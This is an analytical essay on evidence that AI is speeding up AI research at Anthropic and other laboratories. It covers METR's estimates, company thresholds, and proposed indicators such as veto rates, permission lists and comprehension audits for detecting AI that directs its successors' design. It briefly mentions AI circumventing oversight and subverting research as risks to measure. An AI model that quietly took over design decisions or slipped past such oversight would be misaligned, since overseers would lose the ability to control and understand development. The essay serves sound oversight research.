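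METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, agents' spending and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions, and METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

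The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's models from before October 2025 and another to its models since then, including three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

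Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Before the project, they had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and because progress depends so much on compute. Their initial doubt makes it less likely that bias led them to this conclusion, but readers still can't see what changed their minds.

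METR says it could be wrong in either direction. It may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently risen again, or to cases where AECI grew more slowly than models' real-world effects. In the other direction, AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Training compute kept growing, but no faster than before, so METR is confident that faster compute growth didn't cause the acceleration. If half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from larger training runs, and that half continued at its old pace, everything else must have improved three times as fast as before for the overall pace to double.

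Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have caused some of this speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought these factors may have started the acceleration but don't account for how long it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the speed-up, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff have no consensus.

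The interviews support a large role for AI but don't establish how large. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's favoured explanation, noting only that it was something other than AI.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not the amount by which AI speeds up research. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplies it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for METR's whole range.

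| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without AI, if AI supplies 80% of the increase | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2.7 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

This leaves out the help AI was already giving before October 2025. If AI had supplied a fifth of the earlier pace, the pace without AI today would be 1.0 instead of 1.2, and the factor in the second row would be 2.

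### Anthropic's twofold test

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Anthropic meets it when AI's contribution doubles the rate at which its models' capabilities improve, so that a year brings two years of progress. The speed-up has to last, because a single unusually good model can double one year's progress without changing the next year's. Anthropic has promised to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time it meets the threshold.

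The test has no agreed method of measurement. Anthropic used to rely mostly on automated research tasks, but its models have since become too capable for them. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, and lowered its confidence in that judgement.

The private version of the same report came closer to the threshold, with a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR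 agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Later estimates were higher. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi. The card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave about 1.7 for the change in the AECI trend, and METR's estimate of 1.9 updates that figure with newer internal models. The 1.7 and 1.9 figures cover progress from all causes, so they can't be compared directly with a threshold for AI's contribution. Ajeya Cotra nevertheless concluded from her METR colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably crossed that threshold.

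In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told prospective shareholders that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, because the second is based on the models Anthropic expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models.

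The November determination is therefore a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate. A company selling shares also has a reason to disclose a risk early, since investors can sue over risks it left out.

### Whether the trend broke because of AI

The most serious challenge to METR's attribution is based on the index's history. In a comment on METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that the highest ECI score across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's models accounted for that acceleration. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their trend also became about twice as steep. Each company sped up once, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration,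 because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, a year later.

This explanation fits the public scores well, as well as METR's finding that the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's evidence on training compute counts against the idea that Anthropic merely increased its spending on reinforcement learning at a growing rate, but a better training method could raise scores without that. The explanation fits the unreleased models less well. Gains from a method adopted in 2025 should eventually shrink, but once METR included the newest models, it considered a permanently steeper trend more likely than a single jump. However, three models are limited evidence against the explanation.

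dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a steeper line. The slope after the jump comes out at about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one, instead of 1.9. A jump makes sense if Mythos Preview was simply a larger model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised that possibility earlier and expected progress to slow again if the extra compute was a one-off. dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about the current rate but that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026. He adds that the error bars are wide enough for the whole break to be noise.

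The ECI has not yet shown a second acceleration for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On METR's chart, Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year, up from 15. Much of Anthropic's acceleration has therefore been catching up with OpenAI and passing it. If Anthropic keeps gaining 29 points a year now that it is in front, the industry's trend must also steepen, and the late arrival of reasoning models would be a hard way to explain that. The change will appear late in the public index, which includes only released models.

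In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His reading doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks. Models could improve twice as fast at those tasks while hardly improving at research that depends on judgement, which is the pattern in the open-ended experiments. But his reading makes it harder to treat a doubled rate of improvement on AECI as a doubled rate of progress towards automating research.

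### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

The self-reports and METR's estimate are closer than they look. If labour makes up a third of research effort, as in the feedback loop calculation, then making every researcher 12 times as productive multiplies research effort by only the cube root of 12, or 2.3. If, in addition, half of past progress came from training compute, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate, capability improves about 1.6 times as fast.

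| Reported uplift | Research effort | Pace of capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Mythos Preview, March) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 (Mythos 5, a few months before October) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 12 (internal model, October) | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Exaggeration by the staff would change the results little. If they reported a true factor of 8 as 12, the last figure falls only from 1.6 to 1.5. The assumed share of labour in research effort matters more. If that share is half, a twelvefold uplift gives 2.2 rather than 1.6. The answers also come from different groups of staff, so the rise from row to row is less certain than it appears in the table.

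Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the estimates cover different dates. The developers in METR's first trial used models from before Claude 4. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. His forecast was an average that would include the months before the strongest internal models existed, whereas METR's figure is for October 2026.

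Staff and compute account for another part. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, and two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments or for running agents. Much of the benefit attributed to AI also depends on money, because agents that run all day use chips that Anthropic has to buy or rent.

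A twofold speed-up under these conditions therefore isn't evidence that the feedback loop would sustain its own acceleration, which requires the pace to keep rising while staff and compute stay fixed. In an analysis that Anthropic redacted, METR looked for anything that would stop the pace from rising further in the next 12 months, including shortages of training compute, experimental compute and data. It found no significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident of this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

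## Indicators that would show AI directing the design of its successors

A useful indicator must clearly distinguish AI that assists researchers from AI that chooses what goes into the next model. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but researchers could get the same speed-up from agents that only carry out instructions.

We can measure the strength of an indicator by dividing its probability if AI directs development by its probability if AI only assists. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that AI directs development at some laboratory, and then learn that AI writes 95% of its code. If we would expect this at 90% of AI-directed laboratories and 80% of the others, the ratio is about 1.1 and the chance rises only to 11%. If we instead learn that AI proposed most of the changes in the final training run, and would expect that at 60% of AI-directed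 laboratories and 10% of the others, the ratio is 6 and the chance rises to 40%.

### Fourteen measures of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Many of these, including benchmark scores, staff-reported productivity and the share of compute that goes to internal agents, would rise whether AI was directing the research or only assisting the people who direct it.

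The share of research spending that goes to compute has this problem too. A laboratory that spends $300 million on staff and $700 million on compute spends 70% on compute. If it buys another $1 billion of compute for larger training runs, the share rises to 85%, even though AI has not taken over any of the work. Algorithmic efficiency, another of the fourteen, improves by the same amount whether a researcher or an AI agent thought of the better method.

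Headcount may even rise before full automation. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable during that period because agents make each researcher more productive. A laboratory might therefore keep hiring until shortly before it stops needing researchers.

Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would be more informative. Researchers who moved from writing code to reviewing it could still be directing the work, but it would be stronger evidence of AI direction if they stopped forming hypotheses and designing experiments. Trials that compare people alone, AI alone and mixed teams would show whether human involvement still improves the results. Like Cotra's milestones, these trials measure what AI could do if a laboratory let it.

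Two of the fourteen measures concern decisions directly. One is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute between teams. Staff would report, for example, whether AI had written the options people chose from or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. A company could add these questions to the forms that managers already sign before a large run. The other measure is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as modifying production code or starting a training run.

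The remaining four measures cover deliberate tests of oversight, tests for misaligned behaviour, defects in AI's work, and real attempts by AI to subvert research. They help show how much oversight a laboratory needs and whether it works, but they don't help show who chose the design.

Developers have good reasons to keep the most informative measures private. Chan and colleagues rate the survey of decisions as highly sensitive, permission lists as moderately to highly sensitive, and benchmark scores and productivity surveys as less sensitive. They suggest that outsiders start by estimating headcount and compute use from public sources, but neither shows who makes the decisions. For sensitive measures, they propose confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide figures. Combined figures could hide the most important case, in which AI makes most of the important decisions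 at one laboratory. For example, the average would be only 20% if AI made 5% of these decisions at four laboratories and 80% at a fifth.

Chan and colleagues also warn that most of their measures lag behind events. Research could be almost fully automated, yet its pace could still be limited by how quickly people set its direction. If AI then took over that task, progress might speed up dramatically while the measures of automation hardly changed.

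### The data that economists want

Cunningham and colleagues ask developers for data mainly to find out whether the feedback loop could sustain its own acceleration. The biggest unknowns on their list are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside laboratories, how research spending is divided among inputs, and direct measures of what models contribute, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces. Whitfill and Cunningham say laboratories have released a lot of useful data but could release much more.

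To estimate efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues want the training compute of models since 2024. They also want efficiency estimates at several scales, to show whether better algorithms help more in large runs. They want spending broken down into staff, data, experimental compute and inference, with staff split by seniority and into researchers and engineers. Finally, they want total yearly spending and a new price index, since no existing index suits a business in which compute gets cheaper while wages do not fall.

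The price index greatly affects the estimate of research effort. Suppose a laboratory divides its budget equally between staff and compute, and doubles its spending in a year when wages rise 10% and the price of compute halves. Its research effort has grown about 2.7-fold. A correct figure would improve the estimate of the return to research, but it would be the same whether people or agents had chosen the experiments.

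The share of technical advances that AI produces is some evidence of whether it is directing the design of its successors, but a simple count could mislead. If AI proposed 90 of the 100 changes in a new model, each saving 0.1% of the training compute, and people proposed the other ten, each saving 5%, then AI supplied 90% of the changes but only about 15% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

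Developers would also have to define what it means for AI to produce an advance. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that its coding model had "proposed fixes" during the training of GPT-5.3-Codex. Counting each fix as an AI advance would hide that people had decided the purpose of the training run. A better record would list who posed the problem and who proposed, tested and accepted the change.

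### Eight indicators

Two of the indicators in the table are measures from Chan and colleagues. A third, where advances originate, is a question Cunningham and colleagues ask. The other indicators follow from the same test.

| Indicator | Meaning if AI directs | Who could measure it | Published? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of changes adopted in the final training run | AI proposed most of the gain without a specific request | Developer, with auditors checking a sample | No | Minor changes swell the count; a person's hint goes unrecorded |
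| Human veto rate | People rarely reject or alter AI's proposals for the next model | Developer, from approval records | No; OpenAI's intervention rate covers ordinary tasks | Good proposals and careless reviewers both give a low rate |
| Progress when staff are absent | Agents start new lines of research and the results hold up | Developer, from logs of holidays or planned absences | No | Agents may only be finishing work that people queued |
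| Compute allocated by AI | AI decides which research questions get compute | Developer, from the job scheduler | No figures; a press report about Google | Agents may run many trials within a plan that people set |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People adopt AI's recommendations on training and scale unchanged | Developer, by survey at sign-off | No | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputations |
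| AI permission list | AI may start large runs or change the recipe without approval | Developer; auditors could compare it with the logs | Not as a full list | Approval may be a formality, or exceptions common |
| Agents started by other agents | Most work begins without a person's request | Developer, from agent logs | No figures | One human request may start a thousand agents |
| Unaided explanation | Nobody on the staff can explain why a change went in | Independent auditors, by interview | No | A person can understand a choice that AI made |

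Reviewers may be right to approve 98% of the agents' proposals, so the veto rate needs a further test. An evaluator could add deliberately flawed proposals to the queue. If reviewers reject 90% of the flawed proposals but only 2% of the genuine ones, they are judging the proposals and finding most of the genuine ones good. If they reject only 5% of the flawed ones, the agents are in effect deciding. Managers could also rank the candidate changes before seeing the agents' ranking, which would show whose choice prevails when the rankings differ.

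Tests of whether AI agents can make progress without staff should last long enough for the agents to run out of instructions. Cotra expects current agents to get stuck within weeks, so a test over a long weekend would show very little. It would also help to count only research that the agents began while staff were away and that people later judged worth adopting. Otherwise, agents could look productive by running thousands of pointless experiments.

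Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) makes the one public claim about compute, reporting that agents already control part of the compute used to develop the next generations of Gemini. This is weak evidence that AI is directing the design of its successors, because an agent that only schedules jobs within a fixed allowance also controls compute. The article covers an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains. According to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), the interview did not give the size of the improvement or a full account of the training process. Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said Google would keep human oversight.

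Anthropic has said a little about who starts its agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, while people state what they want and step in only when something goes wrong. Cherny placed Anthropic at step 3, "pushing toward 4". Step 4 would be a real change in how the company works, but people could still choose the research questions.

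The last indicator in the table comes from the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues note that Claude can "lead" a task without anyone understanding the output. If nobody can explain why one design beat the alternatives, people are unlikely to have chosen it on its merits.

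### Two laboratories where the code share misleads

In a hypothetical laboratory, staff write 20 lines of code for every 80 that AI agents write. A year later, the staff write as much code as before, but the agents now write 1,980 lines for every 20 of theirs, mostly tests, charts and variants of experiments. AI's share of the code has risen from 80% to 99%. The staff still choose the research questions and reject half of the agents' proposals. When the staff take two weeks off, the agents carry out their remaining instructions and then stop.

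In another hypothetical lab, AI's share of the code falls from 99% to 80% because the company, after a security incident, hires engineers to write its access controls and monitoring software by hand. Meanwhile, AI agents begin choosing the mixture of training data and the reinforcement learning tasks. These choices take only a few lines in a settings file, but they affect what the next model can do and how it behaves. The head of research used to debate such choices for days and now approves nearly all of them within minutes.

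| | Laboratory A, before | Laboratory A, after | Laboratory B, before | Laboratory B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of code | 80% | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| Adopted changes that AI proposed | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| AI proposals that people reject | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Trial compute spent on questions AI chose | 5% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| New research begun during two weeks without staff | None | None | None | 11 projects |

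The code share alone would misleadingly suggest that laboratory A was moving towards AI direction and laboratory B away from it. Laboratory B's 3% rejection rate would be ambiguous alone, since it could mean that agents were responding well to human requests. That explanation is less likely because agents also began projects without staff.

### What OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds measure

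Both companies have written thresholds for AI research capability, but these thresholds mostly concern how much a model could help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. As Chan and colleagues quote it, a model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model can therefore reach High while people make every decision. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High in November, so the model is a much better assistant than researchers had in 2024, but it might not be directing any research.

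OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closer to describing an AI that directs the design of its successors. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the threshold relies on the phrase "superhuman research-scientist" without giving a criterion for it. Models already exceed people at some narrow research tasks, so the threshold needs to specify which tasks count. Even a clear criterion would measure a model's ability and would not show whether the model makes the design decisions. The critique also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

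OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it doesn't plan to release. These earlier safeguards matter for recursive self-improvement because a model can help build its successor without being released. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

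OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity partly shows what Critical means in practice. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model, for its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already described work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute bill and that the company was rewriting the framework. The thresholds for self-improvement may therefore change.

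Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists machine learning research as a critical capability area. According to Chan and colleagues, it recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Like Anthropic's twofold test, this standard concerns the pace of progress, which could rise a great deal while humans still direct the work. Security also protects mainly against theft or misuse by outsiders, and doesn't determine how much the company lets the model decide. Google assesses its new models against the framework, most recently in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

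OpenAI has since suggested a different measure for setting industry-wide limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI has published, because they depend on its internal code. Perplexity also wouldn't show whether people or AI designed a model, because two equally good models would score the same.

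Developers have not yet tied the indicators they publish to any action. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a threshold on its automation measures that would trigger limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. Some of this is because useful thresholds are hard to choose. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion. A limit on the share of AI-written code, for example, is very concrete but would have stopped laboratory A instead of laboratory B.

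### What laws and auditors can require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models that a developer uses only internally. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer can meet this requirement by describing its procedures, without reporting the number of design changes that AI proposed or the number that people rejected.

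The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but this doesn't help identify who designed a model. The Act also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand those systems' abilities and limits, though Bodkin and colleagues say it doesn't specify well how much they must understand. In the United States, federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), although the Democrats' coming majority in Congress could change that.

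Outside auditors depend mainly on what developers agree to show them, as METR did at Anthropic. Existing voluntary standards may not change this. For example, AEF-1, which Bodkin and colleagues describe, covers evaluators' independence and their access to AI systems, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process or the people involved. Under a more demanding proposal with four levels of assurance, auditors at the second level and above would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how the work is really done. That would be enough to check approval records against what people remember, and so measure the origin of changes and the veto rate.

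In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposes that federal law require them, along with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a highly capable new model help improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

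A waiting period, during which researchers would work with older models, would also let evaluators compare progress before and after researchers began using the new model. This comparison would measure how much the laboratory gains from the new model, but not whether the model directs the research. To enforce the wait, however, inspectors would need records of which model worked on which part of a successor, and developers could add who proposed and who accepted each change with little extra work.

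## Whether the change would arrive in stages

A waiting period between models would help most if AI took over research slowly enough for people to notice and respond. That depends on whether research tasks pass to AI one after another and whether the pace of AI progress rises smoothly. The first can happen without the second, since a laboratory could hand over its tasks one at a time for five years and see little acceleration until it handed over the last one.

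*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026, describes the handover as already under way and unlikely to happen in one recognisable event. It also warns that outsiders could miss a large change of pace, just as someone by a road might see little difference between a car doing 200 miles per hour and one doing 300.

### Why tasks would pass to AI one at a time

AI is much better at some research tasks than at others. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best score on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where agents further train small open models, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. A laboratory that relied on these results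 would let agents rerun old experiments well before it let them run the later stages of training.

The order in which AI takes over research tasks probably depends largely on the resources needed to check the results. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that AI helps most where checking takes few resources, decisions about the architecture and the final training run would be among the last that people hand over to AI.

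Each handover also creates more work for people elsewhere in the process. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. If an engineer spent 10% of the week on review in 2024, reviewing eight times as much code with the same care would take 80%. Anthropic estimates that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. So AI can take over some of the reviewing, and the bottleneck will move again, perhaps to choosing among ideas.

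The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". In a 2026 passage quoted by Cunningham, Jones argues that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, but only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. He is writing about whole economies, but a laboratory with one slow step has the same problem. If he is right, early automation may disappoint, and much of the benefit could arrive late, when few weak links remain.

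### Growth spurts

Uneven abilities can make progress speed up and then slow down again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their example, training requires two processes whose compute costs add together, and AI can improve only one of them. Overall efficiency A then follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and A₂ that of the process it can. Suppose each process costs 50 units at the start, AI halves the cost of the second one every year, and the first stays as it is. In the fifth year, AI learns to improve both.

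| Year | Cost of first process | Cost of second process | Total | Gain in efficiency that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% |
| 5 | 25 | 1.6 | 26.6 | 100% |

AI remains equally effective on the second process, but by the fourth year that process accounts for so little of the cost that halving it again hardly matters. An observer judging the feedback loop by a single year's results would think it had failed in the fourth year and that an explosion had begun in the fifth.

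A spurt also ends when an algorithm nears a natural limit, as with the kernel whose speed can at most double. The loop might therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration only for a while. METR's evidence for a lasting change at Anthropic comes largely from three unreleased models, which are too few to rule out a long spurt.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. They expect the acceleration to favour work that a program can check, such as software, games and mathematics. Models might then solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and help to find new materials while improving slowly at messier work. Because these fields matter in themselves, a narrow acceleration would still affect the economy, though very unevenly.

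The same split could appear within AI research. Agents might keep raising benchmark scores without finding the ideas that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes exploiting an existing paradigm, which current systems do well, from creating a new one. It predicts that researchers and agents will at first create new paradigms together. The experiments so far fit this view, since agents did well when they had a score to improve but badly when they had to interpret a failed test.

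Even if models improved quickly at everything, their effects on the rest of the world would come more slowly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, regulation, old computer systems and political opposition as sources of delay, and expresses doubt that growth in the wider economy will become super-exponential this decade. Anthropic observes that, even with more intelligence, it takes decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. Opposition can also slow the AI laboratories themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local resistance caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

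### Amdahl's law

The main argument against a smooth rise in pace uses a rule from computing, Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the whole. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a research project needs 100 days of human work and AI does 80 of those days' work instantly, 20 days remain and the project goes five times as fast. If AI does 95 days' work, five days remain and it goes 20 times as fast. If AI does 99, one day remains and it goes 100 times as fast. Going from 80% to 99% automation therefore makes the project another 20 times faster.

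The speedup is smaller if AI's share of the work takes time instead of being instant. When AI does 80% of a 100-day project at ten times human speed, the project takes 20 days of human work and eight days of AI work, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast.

| Share of work automated | AI's part is instantaneous | AI's part is 100 times as fast | AI's part is 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
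| 80% | 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 100% | No limit | 100 | 10 |

In the last column, taking over the final 1% of the work raises the pace by only about 9%, because AI's own work already takes up nearly all the time. The dispute over whether the change would be abrupt therefore depends mainly on how much faster than people AI does the work it has taken over. If AI's work takes almost no time, the remaining human work limits the pace, and automating the last of it causes a large jump, whereas most of the gain comes earlier if AI's work is slow.

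Automation could make writing code nearly instantaneous, but experiments would still take time to run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training runs can take three months or more. If a developer needs a year for each new model and can't shorten a three-month run, no amount of automation will make it more than four times as fast. Developers might get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model in the later stages of training, or by training more efficiently, but Chan, Winter and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can help.

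When AI's work is very fast, the pace of change also depends on how the human share of the work shrinks, and the change ends abruptly only if AI takes over the last tasks in quick succession. Suppose people still do 20% of the work. If their share halves every year, the speed-up doubles every year, from 5 to 10, 20 and 40, which is fast but regular. If their share instead falls by five percentage points a year, the speed-up goes from 5 to 6.7, 10 and 20, and in the fourth year it has no limit.

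*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the last 5% of the work could consist of taste, creativity or bureaucracy, and better models wouldn't necessarily remove these limits. A company can also reorganise its work to avoid a slow step. The post compares this to the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which invented much cheaper ways of manufacturing instead of copying Western research, but needed years of trial and regulatory negotiation. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, so there is no measurement to put into the formula.

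### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

People were arguing about how abrupt the change would be well before any laboratory had research agents. They called the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the "takeoff". Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 post that a process that improves itself should either level off or accelerate explosively.

Growth is steady only if the total elasticity E is exactly 1, which is unlikely in a real system. But E can be close to 1, and if it is just above 1, the acceleration would be hard to notice for years. E can also change as AI takes over more tasks. So Yudkowsky's reasoning shows that exactly steady growth is unlikely, but not that growth would depart from it suddenly.

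The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that the change would be more continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will use it. His test, as Cunningham quotes it, counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and as fast otherwise.

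Christiano's term "slow" is misleading, because doubling output in four years still takes growth of about 19% a year. In 2008, Robin Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at about 15 years, or growth of roughly 5% a year. If annual growth rose from 5% to 15%, 20%, 20% and then 25% before reaching 100%, output would double over the four years before the jump to 100%, and Christiano would call the takeoff slow. He would call it fast if growth went straight from 5% to 100%.

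Progress inside the laboratories so far looks more like Christiano's account. Mediocre research agents came first, and developers used them at once. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, with people still choosing the research questions. Yudkowsky's prediction concerns systems that are good at improving themselves, and no such system exists yet, so this evidence doesn't refute him.

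Christiano's test could still classify the takeoff as fast, because it measures world output, which AI has hardly changed. This would happen if AI progress accelerated for years in narrow capabilities and then spread quickly, even if researchers had handed over their work gradually. Christiano would then have been right that AI research changed gradually, but the rest of the world would have experienced something closer to the abrupt change Yudkowsky expected.

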